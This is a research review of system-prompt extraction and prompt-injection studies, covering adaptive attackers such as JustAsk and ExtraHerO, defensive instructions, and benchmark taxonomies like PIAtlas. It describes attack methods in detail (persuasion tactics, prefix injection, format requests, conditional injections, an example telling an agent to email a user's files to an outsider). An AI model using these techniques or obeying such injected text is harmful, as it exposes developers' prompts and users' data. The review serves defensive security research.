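Its protection weakened when the attacker could keep improving a message. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite attacks for 100 rounds and used the true prompt to pick the most successful attempts, which a real attacker couldn't do. After 90 rounds, semantic similarity had risen to about 0.67, from 0.13 in the main test, though most of the leaked text was paraphrased. Giving less weight to $L_u$ in training restored much of the protection.

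## Attacks that choose a method to suit the target

The 100 rounds of rewriting that weakened AREA were an adaptive attack, in which the attacker chooses or alters messages based on how the target behaves. Most of the benchmarks described so far use a static catalogue, a list of attacks that a tester replays unchanged against every target.

Automated search came first. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a query token by token until a model on the researchers' own computer recited its practice prompts. Sending the same four finished queries to 50 applications on Poe recovered 68% of the system prompts exactly, compared with 20% or less for earlier attacks. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the target's answers to guide the search. It trained an attack model by rewarding it when an answer resembled the target's system prompt, then tried the model's five best messages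 on 58 new prompts. On GPT-4o, the average Rouge score was 0.77, compared with 0.52 for handwritten attacks.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers tend to use the word for an attacker who knows the defence, and security researchers for one who refines an attack through repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues tested AREA against both kinds of attacker. JustAsk, the program in the study by Zheng and colleagues, is adaptive only in the second sense, because it starts without knowing the target's defences.

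### JustAsk's 28 methods

In a study released in January 2026 and revised in June, Zheng and colleagues describe JustAsk, an AI coding agent that attacks other models. It has 14 single-turn methods, which use one message each, and 14 multi-turn methods, which spread the request over a conversation.

| | Structural | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Roleplay, formatting, obfuscation, translation, continuation, framing | Authority, evidence, scarcity, social proof, unity, reciprocity, liking, introspection |
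| Multi-turn | Confirmation, completion, format pivot, distraction, semantic progression, actor network, reframing | Foot in the door, low ball, bait and switch, self-reference, door in the face, that's not all, role escalation |

Structural methods change the form or setting of the request. Earlier sections describe formatting, obfuscation and translation. Continuation gives the model the start of a text to complete, and framing presents the request as routine work such as writing documentation.

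Persuasive methods give the model a reason to comply, which may be a claim of authority, supposed research findings, a deadline, the example of other AI systems, a shared goal, an exchange of favours or flattery. In introspection, the attacker asks the model to reflect on itself and describe what guides its behaviour. Several multi-turn methods take their names from the psychology of persuasion. In foot in the door, for instance, the attacker starts with a small request and works up to a large one, while in door in the face the attacker starts with a large request and retreats to a smaller one.

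The researchers attribute the success of structural methods to mismatched generalisation and that of persuasive methods to competing objectives, the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed. Some methods fit this division poorly. Introspection counts as persuasive although it offers no argument, and roleplay counts as structural although it usually makes a plain English request and invents a reason for the model to agree. A high success rate for structural methods as a group would therefore not show that a model's main weakness is unfamiliar formats.

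The paper also numbers its methods differently in different places, so some of its results for individual methods are hard to interpret.

### How the agent chooses

Zheng and colleagues call JustAsk "self-evolving", but its 28 methods never change. The agent learns which of them to prefer on a particular target. It gives each method $s$ a score and uses the method with the highest one:

$$\text{score}(s) = \bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

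Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the share of attempts with the method that have succeeded on this target, $n_s$ is the number of those attempts, and $N$ is the total number of attempts across all methods. The first term favours methods that have worked, and the second favours methods that the agent has rarely tried, since an early failure may have been bad luck.

Suppose the agent has only two methods. Formatting has worked three times out of six, and translation has failed once. Formatting scores about 1.31 and translation 1.97, so the agent tries translation again. If translation keeps failing, formatting overtakes it after translation's third failure in total.

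The formula can't have had much influence on JustAsk's early choices. It has no finite value for an untried method, and the usual convention is to try every method once before repeating any. With 28 methods and a limit of 20 attempts per model, an agent that followed this convention would never repeat a method. Some of the controlled tests allowed only three attempts. JustAsk also has the agent reason about the target before choosing a method, and that reasoning probably explains much of the agent's behaviour.

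### JustAsk against static catalogues

Zheng and colleagues compared JustAsk with three attacks that do not adapt to the target: Raccoon's handwritten messages, PLeak's optimised queries, and output2prompt, a model trained to infer a system prompt from an application's answers. Each attack had three attempts to extract the same 1,168-token prompt from four models. The table shows how close in meaning the best attempt came to the prompt.

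| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
| output2prompt | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |

Raccoon's score was 26% lower on GPT-4o than on DeepSeek V3, while JustAsk's was only 3% lower. The researchers conclude that static attacks collapse on harder targets while JustAsk stays stable. But Raccoon did much better than JustAsk on DeepSeek and Gemini, matched it on Claude, and had a higher average (0.84 against 0.76). JustAsk's small decline also depends on using DeepSeek as the easy target. The decline is 10% when measured from Gemini, where JustAsk scored highest.

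JustAsk's lead over Raccoon on GPT-4o was 0.026, measured on a single prompt. In a separate test, the researchers ran JustAsk three times on each of six models, and the standard deviation was at least 0.05 on five of them, so a lead of 0.026 could easily be chance. The limit of three attempts also leaves most of Raccoon's 52 attacks unused, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose which to send.

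Another test, apparently with the same prompt, compared ways of using the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Strategy | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Introspection only | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Methods chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

With three attempts, a plain request beat both JustAsk and Raccoon's 0.757 on the same model. With ten attempts, choosing methods at random nearly matched JustAsk, while the two strategies that relied on one kind of request had barely improved. Most of the gain therefore came from trying different methods, and JustAsk's way of choosing them mainly produced that gain sooner. For a developer who can try every attack, a varied set matters more than a clever rule for picking the next one.

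The most effective method differed between models. JustAsk came to prefer JSON formatting on GPT-4o and a request framed as API documentation on Claude Sonnet 4. These are only two models, but the difference suggests that a tester who reused the best attack from one on the other would probably underestimate the second model's weakness.

A test on five working products, with 15 JustAsk attempts on each, makes a stronger case for adaptation. JustAsk averaged 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Raccoon. It did better than Raccoon on every product except Google's Gemini CLI, a programming tool, although its lead on Cursor was only 0.003. Adding Raccoon's messages to JustAsk's methods raised the average to 0.72, and the combination matched or beat every static attack on all five products. The true prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are available in public source code. The other three products are closed,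 and the paper doesn't explain what text it used for comparison for those.

*AutoPI* (2026), another paper on prompt injection, argues that testing against a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to those attacks, and repeats the advice to report the number of attempts behind each result. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 support that advice, since JustAsk did worse than the plain request after three attempts but better after five.

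Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker, but AdvGuard, the detector by Nayan and colleagues, examines related messages as a group only once there are 30 of them. JustAsk needed an average of only 2.8 turns per model in its largest test. AdvGuard's design also assumes that an attacker doesn't spread the requests over several accounts.

### The claim of 100% success

Zheng and colleagues report extracting the system prompt from all 41 models in that largest test. They had no true prompts for most of these models, so they relied on agreement between answers. Their consistency score averages the similarity between answers obtained with the same method and the similarity between answers obtained with different methods. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as success.

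The success rate depends heavily on that cut-off, falling to 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. The researchers chose 0.7 after examining the scores of successful and failed attempts, but they don't report how similar the answers from two unrelated models would be. Without that comparison, a score above 0.7 may mean only that a model described itself in much the same way twice.

In their own worked example, two answers score 0.891 for similarity, although nearly any chatbot could give either one without reading a system prompt. Each answer names the model's developer, promises to be helpful, safe and honest, and declines harmful requests. In the PromptKeeper tests, a model with no prompt to leak also scored high, at 73.2 out of 100, though those tests used different prompts and perhaps a different measure of similarity.

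Some of the 41 models may not have had a system prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many companies' models. A model used this way often has only the system prompt the caller supplies, and the paper doesn't mention supplying one for this test. A provider can add its own text, but an outsider can't assume that it has.

The recovered texts give further reason for doubt. The researchers sorted them by quality:

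| Quality | Share of models | What the answers contained |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 2% | Actual prompt text, from Grok only |
| Strong | 29% | Specific rules and an order of priority |
| Weak | 68% | The model's identity and generic principles |

Eleven models (26.8%) also named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. A genuine system prompt that names the developer would presumably name the right one, so these models were probably repeating something from their training data. Step3, a StepFun model, named three different developers depending on the method, but the attack on it still counted as a success because its consistency score was 0.77.

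JustAsk recovered real instructions in cases that the researchers could check. The text it extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. The researchers also used it on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has a main agent and several subagents. The main agent disclosed its instructions when asked. The text extracted from one subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to instructions that other people had recovered from the program's files.

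These cases are good evidence of leakage, but the 100% figure also includes models that may only have described their usual behaviour. It therefore isn't comparable with the 86% reported by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, which is the share of models that disclosed a planted code.

### Defensive instructions on four frontier models

Zheng and colleagues tested defences on system prompts they wrote for four models that were at the frontier in January 2026. They tested each without a defence, with a plain defensive instruction, and with a longer instruction describing the kinds of attack in JustAsk. The table gives the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt.

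| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Instruction describing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction was a single sentence that politely asked the model not to share its configuration. The 6.0% reduction was an average, and results ranged from a 14% reduction on Grok to a slight increase on Claude. The longer instruction was about 2,500 characters long and also told the model how to word a refusal. Its effect was more consistent, with a reduction of at least 15% on every model.

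These percentages probably understate the protection, because an answer that leaks nothing would still have some similarity to the prompt. If such an answer scored 0.45, the part of the average score that reflects a leak would have fallen by about half, from 0.269 to 0.137. The researchers give no score for an answer without a leak, yet they take every model's score staying above 0.5 as evidence that attackers could still learn a great deal.

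The true baseline could be fairly high, because the researchers based each test prompt on the identity and guidelines they had extracted from the same model earlier. The model might therefore match the prompt just by describing how it normally behaves.

The researchers first planted secrets such as access keys in the prompts, but dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and rarely appear in real prompts. The models may therefore have revealed the rules around a key but not the key itself, and a similarity score for the whole prompt would hardly show the omission.

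The longer instruction also listed all the methods that JustAsk used. No unlisted method was tested, so the results can't show whether any protection came from general caution or from recognising a listed attack.

### Keywords recovered from a chatbot and six agents

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies longer prompts and applications that show the user only part of their output. Its adaptive attack, ExtraHerO, reconstructs a prompt section by section and revises its questions based on what is still missing. The paper compares ExtraHerO with five earlier attacks. The targets were a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 system prompts and six agents that operate phones, web browsers or computers.

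A word-overlap score can overstate a leak as well as miss one. In one example, a prompt tells an agent to check a user's calendar. An extracted version that says the agent must refuse scores 84 out of 100 on Rouge-L, because most of the words match. An accurate version in a structured format scores only 27.

They therefore introduced structural keyword matching, or SKM. It starts from a list of the terms that define the system prompt's identity, subject, operations and restrictions, and measures how many of them the extracted text contains:

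$$\text{SKM} = 100 \times \frac{\text{structural keywords recovered}}{\text{structural keywords in the system prompt}}$$

SKM is less sensitive to filler words, but it also counts words that any customer would see in a normal answer. In one attack, the chatbot replied in its standard report form that it lacked the requested information. The attack still scored 42.85 because the names of the form's fields are structural keywords.

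The chatbot and the agents all ran on GPT-4o, but the attacks had very different results on them. A plain request recovered an average of 16.5% of the keywords from the chatbot but none from any of the agents. ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% from the chatbot and between 4% and 77% from the agents. A developer who tested an agent only with plain requests would have concluded that it leaked nothing.

The comparison doesn't show why the plain request failed against the agents, because the chatbot received the attack as a user's message, while the agents read it on a web page and could answer only by typing on the screen. The agents may have treated the text as part of the page and ignored it, or they may have lacked a convenient way to output a long reply.

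Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with a later prompt injection. On the chatbot, the injection succeeded 13% of the time without extracted text and 77% of the time with text extracted by ExtraHerO. But output2prompt's text raised the rate to 41%, even though it contained under 1% of the keywords. The researchers worded the injection differently when they included extracted text, which may account for much of the increase.

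### One defensive instruction against six attacks

Li and colleagues tested a defensive instruction only on the chatbot. They told GPT-4o to ignore all requests to output its instructions, reveal its configuration or share its initial prompt. The table shows SKM and semantic similarity, both out of 100, without and with this instruction.

| Attack | Mechanism | SKM | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
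| Naive | Asks for the prompt or tells the model to repeat it | 13.44 → 2.67 | 54.08 → 49.42 |
| RememberTheStart | Gives the likely start of the prompt and asks for the rest | 24.92 → 14.81 | 62.54 → 47.41 |
| T-GPS | Drafts a prompt from the application's description of itself, then refines it | 19.80 → 12.79 | 63.66 → 63.66 |
| PRSA | Infers the prompt from the content and style of the application's answers | 5.36 → 7.42 | 58.38 → 61.00 |
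| output2prompt | Infers the prompt from answers to four fixed questions | 1.11 → 1.79 | 42.40 → 43.18 |
| ExtraHerO | Reconstructs the prompt in sections | 49.90 → 14.60 | 81.41 → 72.64 |

The instruction reduced the naive attack's SKM by 80% and RememberTheStart's by 41%. A developer who tested only the naive attack would have greatly overestimated the protection. Li and colleagues call RememberTheStart a prefix-injection attack, but it is closer to Raccoon's fill-in-the-blank attack because it supplies the start of the system prompt rather than words of agreement.

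SKM rose slightly for PRSA and output2prompt. Both attacks question the application about itself and work backwards from the answers. They never ask for the system prompt, so the instruction doesn't clearly forbid any of their requests. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but there's no obvious reason why it would make these attacks more successful. Increases this small may be chance, since PRSA's scores varied widely between prompts in the main experiment.

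The instruction also appears more effective when measured by SKM than by semantic similarity. ExtraHerO's SKM fell by 71% but its semantic similarity fell by only 11%, which suggests that it still recovered the general purpose of the prompts but far fewer of the specific terms. T-GPS's SKM fell by a third, but its similarity is exactly the same with and without the defence, so one of the published figures may be a mistake.

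The figures without a defence don't match those in the main experiment either. ExtraHerO scored 49.90 in the defence test and 30.89 in the main experiment, so the defence test probably used different prompts or fewer of them.

Without the defence, ExtraHerO's SKM was twice RememberTheStart's. With the defence, their SKM was about the same, so ExtraHerO lost its advantage in recovering keywords. The rules of the test may partly explain this. If the application recognised an attack and refused, Li and colleagues stopped the attack and counted it as a failure. ExtraHerO adapts to answers, but these rules prevented it from adapting to refusals, which are the main way a defensive instruction works. A real attacker could read the refusal and try something else, as JustAsk does.

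## What the catalogues of attacks cover and leave out

Even an adaptive program such as JustAsk picks from a list of methods that someone drew up, and the lists differ. The table compares only the categories and definitions in four of them. The four are Raccoon's (Wang and colleagues), JustAsk's (Zheng and colleagues), the one Gakh and Bahsi used to test detectors, and the one in *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026), a study of prompt injection by a different Wang.

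| List | Prefix injection | Multilingual attacks | Formatting requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon, 14 categories | Own category | Own category (translation) | None for file formats; obfuscation includes requests for encoded answers |
| JustAsk, 28 methods | None; continuation is nearest | Own category (translation) | Two categories (formatting and format pivot); obfuscation includes requests for encoded answers |
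| Gakh and Bahsi, 5 techniques | Own category | None | None |
| AttackEval, 10 categories | None | None | None; instruction wrapping is nearest |

None of the three attacks has a category in all four lists, and AttackEval has no category for any of them. Its instruction wrapping puts the attacker's message inside JSON or XML, but doesn't ask for the answer in that form. JustAsk's continuation gives the model an opening to continue, but the opening doesn't include words of agreement. A developer could therefore block every attack in AttackEval and still not know whether the defence stops prefix injection or requests for a YAML file.

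The same name can also cover different attacks. In AttackEval and in Gakh and Bahsi's tests, obfuscation disguises only the request, while in Raccoon and JustAsk it can also disguise the answer. Two success rates for "obfuscation" may therefore measure different weaknesses.

### AttackEval's filters and its formula

AttackEval has 25 messages in each category. Its target is a simulated email assistant with three increasingly strict filters, and an attack succeeds if it gets past the filter. No language model has to follow the attack's instructions, so without a filter the success rate is 100% in every category by definition.

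Role impersonation, which gives the model a persona without restrictions, got past the keyword filter 68% of the time, the second-highest rate of the ten categories. Against the strictest filter, it had the lowest rate, 12%. Obfuscation had the highest rate against both filters, 84% and 76% respectively. Results against one filter therefore predicted results against the other well for obfuscation but very poorly for role impersonation.

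Wang also reports that combined attacks succeed up to 97.6% of the time, but calculated these figures instead of testing the combinations. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the success rates of two techniques, the formula is

$$P_{A+B} = P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is an assumed bonus of 0.04 to 0.14. For obfuscation with emotional manipulation, the first three terms give 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.33, or about 0.87, and the bonus adds 0.11.

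Those three terms give the probability that at least one of two separate messages gets through. A combined message passes through the filter only once, and a filter that recognises either technique would block it. If the two techniques evaded the filter independently, the combined message would get through about 33% of the time (0.76 × 0.44). The formula can't give a result below the better technique's rate, so using it assumes that combining techniques helps. Gakh and Bahsi did send combined attacks, and their GPT-4o judge recognised them more easily.

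### Nine dimensions of prompt injection

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe each attack by nine properties instead of giving it one place in a list. They study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. They exclude messages that the user types, although most prompt-leakage attacks arrive that way. The last column below therefore goes beyond their paper.

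| Dimension | The two categories | Relevance to prompt leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Only if the attack arrives in a document or web page |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | Yes, for requests split over several messages |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Only if the attack arrives in a document or web page |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after translation or decoding | Yes, for requests in another language or an encoding |
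| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Yes, for invented exceptions such as a secret phrase |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change, or a change to the agent's memory or settings | Only if the application keeps such a memory |
| Topic relation | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Partly, since a request can look like the application's normal work |
| Intended effect | Changes the agent's actions, or only the content | Partly, since an agent could email the prompt instead of printing it |
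| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | Only if the agent is working for someone else |

To be included, a dimension had to express something the others didn't, and a change of category had to affect what a defence must observe or do. The format of the answer would pass this test for prompt leakage, because it affects what an output filter can catch, but it isn't among the nine dimensions. Interpretability concerns the attacker's instruction, so a plain English request to output the prompt in French, YAML or Morse code gets the same label as a request for the original text.

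### Nine benchmarks and their gaps

Chang and colleagues labelled nine benchmarks by hand, as finely as each one allowed. In AgentDojo, which gives agents tasks such as handling email or bank payments, they labelled each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They labelled only the four scenarios in LLMail-Inject, a collection of 208,095 distinct attacks from a competition to trick an email assistant, so those labels can't show how much individual attacks varied in wording. When a benchmark didn't provide information they needed, such as whether the agent trusts the source, they marked the dimension as unknown.

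Most attacks were visible, readable, unconditional, contained in one payload and not aimed at the agent's memory. Attacks that differed in any of these ways came mainly from benchmarks built to study them. StepJack, for example, specialises in attacks split over several payloads.

They then checked which properties occurred together. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories:

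$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

The nine benchmarks together left 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%) untested. Of these, 15 were among the 36 combinations that pair two of the rarer categories, and only four were among the other 108. A combination counted as covered if it appeared in any benchmark, so a covered combination may still have very few examples.

Chang and colleagues treated encoded and translated instructions differently in this count because a tester can easily make them from existing attacks. That is true of Base64, but a good translation into Basque takes more work. The count is therefore less informative about multilingual attacks than about most of the other properties.

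### New cases for the gaps

To see whether the gaps mattered, the researchers took 40 user tasks from AgentDojo and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. They had GPT-5.6-Terra rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. A second program checked the labels and accepted 35 cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

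This check depends on judgements that people can dispute. In a separate test of the labelling, one attack told the agent to act if a calculation gave −1, then supplied the calculation 0 − 1. A model labelled the attack conditional, but the human label was unconditional because the condition was always true.

The researchers ran the original and rewritten cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, alone and with four defences. They also tested SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

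| Configuration | How the defence works | Original attacks that succeeded, of 40 | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna alone | No added defence | 0 | 7 |
| With CaMeL | Keeps planning separate from untrusted data and restricts the agent's actions | 0 | 1 |
| With MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task hidden and compares its behaviour | 0 | 8 |
| With a DeBERTa detector | Classifies text with a small model | 0 | 3 |
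| With PromptArmor | Has a language model find and remove injected instructions | 0 | 3 |
| SecAlign-70B | Relies on the model's training | 0 | 7 |

The rewritten cases changed every defence's result. All six configurations had looked perfect against the original attacks, but the researchers had chosen Luna partly because it resisted all of those attacks by itself. On the rewritten cases, MELON did no better than no defence. This fits its design, because MELON hides the user's request in one run, and an instruction that applies only when the user asks for a certain thing stays inactive in that run.

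The agent still completed 90% of users' tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL's attack rate may be low partly because an agent that finishes fewer tasks gives an attacker fewer answers to alter.

It's unclear how much of the increase came from the three new properties. Chang and colleagues caution that the rewritten cases can also differ in their user tasks, goals and success criteria. In one published example, the original attack tells the agent to email all the user's files to an outsider, while the content-only version tells it to add a line with a support address to its answer. A model might obey the second instruction simply because it seems harmless. The experiment is good evidence that a score of zero depended on the choice of cases, but weaker evidence that conditions or topics in particular defeat defences.

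### Four ways to classify one attack

Suppose a web page tells a shopping agent, in French, to begin its reply with words of agreement and then print its system prompt. Its label depends on what the taxonomy is built around:

| Basis of the taxonomy | Label |
|---|---|
| Wording | Translation and prefix injection |
| Weakness exploited | Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives |
| Attacker's goal | Prompt leakage |
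| Route of delivery | Indirect injection through a web page |

Anyone can classify an attack by its wording from the text alone, but a list based on wording grows with every new trick. Classifying attacks by goal shows a developer what is at risk, but it gives every attack in Raccoon the same label. Classifying them by route of delivery shows where a check is needed. For instance, a filter on the user's messages would never be applied to this web page.

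The weakness exploited should be the most useful basis for classifying attacks when predicting whether resistance to one carries over to another. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires a theory of why models fail. AttackEval classes an invented persona as a syntactic attack, one that works on the surface of the text, and an invented story as a semantic or social one. Raccoon puts both in a single category, cognitive hacking. A developer who followed AttackEval might expect these attacks to need different defences, while one who followed Raccoon would expect the same defence to work on both.

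### PIAtlas and a space without an end

No list can contain every attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that a 50-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{250}$ possible forms. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of paper that organises earlier research.) Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, therefore starts with how a model handles an instruction. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the message could change to make the model comply. They identify six parts of the message that could change and make each one a class.

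The table also gives the share of attack templates that use each class. It compares 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where contestants could adapt to live defences.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
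| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with fake system markers | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, for example with an encoding or another language | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

PIAtlas covers prompt injection in general, including messages typed by the user. It treats prompt leakage as one possible goal of an attack, and it does not classify attacks by goal or route of delivery, so all six of its classes apply to prompt leakage. Its percentages may not hold for prompt leakage alone, because they come from attacks with many different goals.

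The benchmarks contained far less obfuscation than the competition, so tuning a defence to them would have covered few of the disguises that contestants preferred. The popularity of those disguises doesn't show that they worked, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their objective. AgentDojo's templates include no output coercion, so a good score on AgentDojo is no evidence that a defence resists prefix injection.

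PIAtlas puts prefix injection and formatting requests in the same class, output coercion, but lists them as separate techniques, "response priming" and "forced format". A tester who checked only that every class was covered could test a formatting request and never try prefix injection. PIAtlas has 34 techniques and, below them, 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis expect both lists to keep growing.

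They add a new class only if an attack meets four conditions. It must work through a part of the message that no existing class covers, not fit as a technique of an existing class, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to handle the parts of the message those classes cover in one decision.

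PIAtlas tests whether its six classes are enough by comparing them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. The researchers matched 779 categories to at least one class and assigned the other 709 to something PIAtlas leaves out, such as delivery or goal. They found none that needed a seventh class. This is encouraging, but they made these assignments themselves, and nearly half the categories fell outside the test. They describe six as an approximation that new evidence could change.

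### One label or several

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) organises research on jailbreaks, not prompt leakage. The version revised in July 2026 covers 272 studies and has separate taxonomies for attacks, defences and model weaknesses. It gives each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide how the method combines techniques.

Attacks in other languages show why this is useful. Hong and colleagues put translation under obfuscation and encoding, together with ciphers and code, but they also list low-resource languages under a different category, blind spots of defences. A request in Zulu could reasonably have both labels, one for how the attacker changed the text and one for why the defence missed it.

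Such cases are common. In PIAtlas, 61.7% of the benchmark templates used more than one class, so a single label for each would have left something out. The labels seem fairly reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned them, and on a sample of 300 they agreed closely with one researcher's labels (0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Suppose a benchmark has 20 encoding attacks, and 15 of them also tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. A model leaks its prompt in response to those 15 and resists the other five. If each attack has only one label, the benchmark reports a 75% success rate for encodings, and the developer tries to fix the wrong weakness. Recording both labels would show the developer that encodings failed without the dictated opening.

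Giving an attack several labels makes category averages harder to interpret, because the same 15 leaks now count towards two categories. Averages can also depend on which methods are included. When Hong and colleagues tested 20 jailbreaks on 11 models, they found that excluding a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another.

### What a full set of categories can miss

A benchmark with an example in every category can still miss variants within a category. PIAtlas would presumably class requests for YAML and for JSON as forced format, but in the Keysight tests GPT-4.1-mini leaked far more prompts as YAML than as JSON. A tester who tried only JSON would have covered the category but underestimated how often the model leaked its prompt.

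Examples from the same benchmark may also resemble each other more than the technique requires. Damianakis and Psounis used a program to group their benchmark templates by similarity, without giving it the labels. Two templates that used the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Each benchmark's writing style evidently had a strong influence on the grouping, so ten more examples by the same authors may add less variety than one by somebody else.

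Raccoon's fourteen categories make 91 pairs, and its compound attacks cover ten of them. In the nine-dimension scheme, there are 672 ways to combine categories from three dimensions and 512 ways to combine categories from all nine. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so Chang and colleagues ask benchmark developers to report which combinations they include and which they left out on purpose, and defence developers to name the categories they don't claim to stop.

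A catalogue can list only attacks that someone has already named. PIAtlas requires three independent sources for each class, which keeps out passing curiosities but also excludes a new kind of attack until it is in circulation. Researchers can simulate an unfamiliar attack by leaving a family of attacks out of a detector's training, but that family still comes from a known list.

Some prompt leakage may not count as prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text that overrides an application's or user's instructions. An application that answers output2prompt's ordinary questions is arguably following its instructions, so even a complete catalogue of prompt injections could omit output2prompt.
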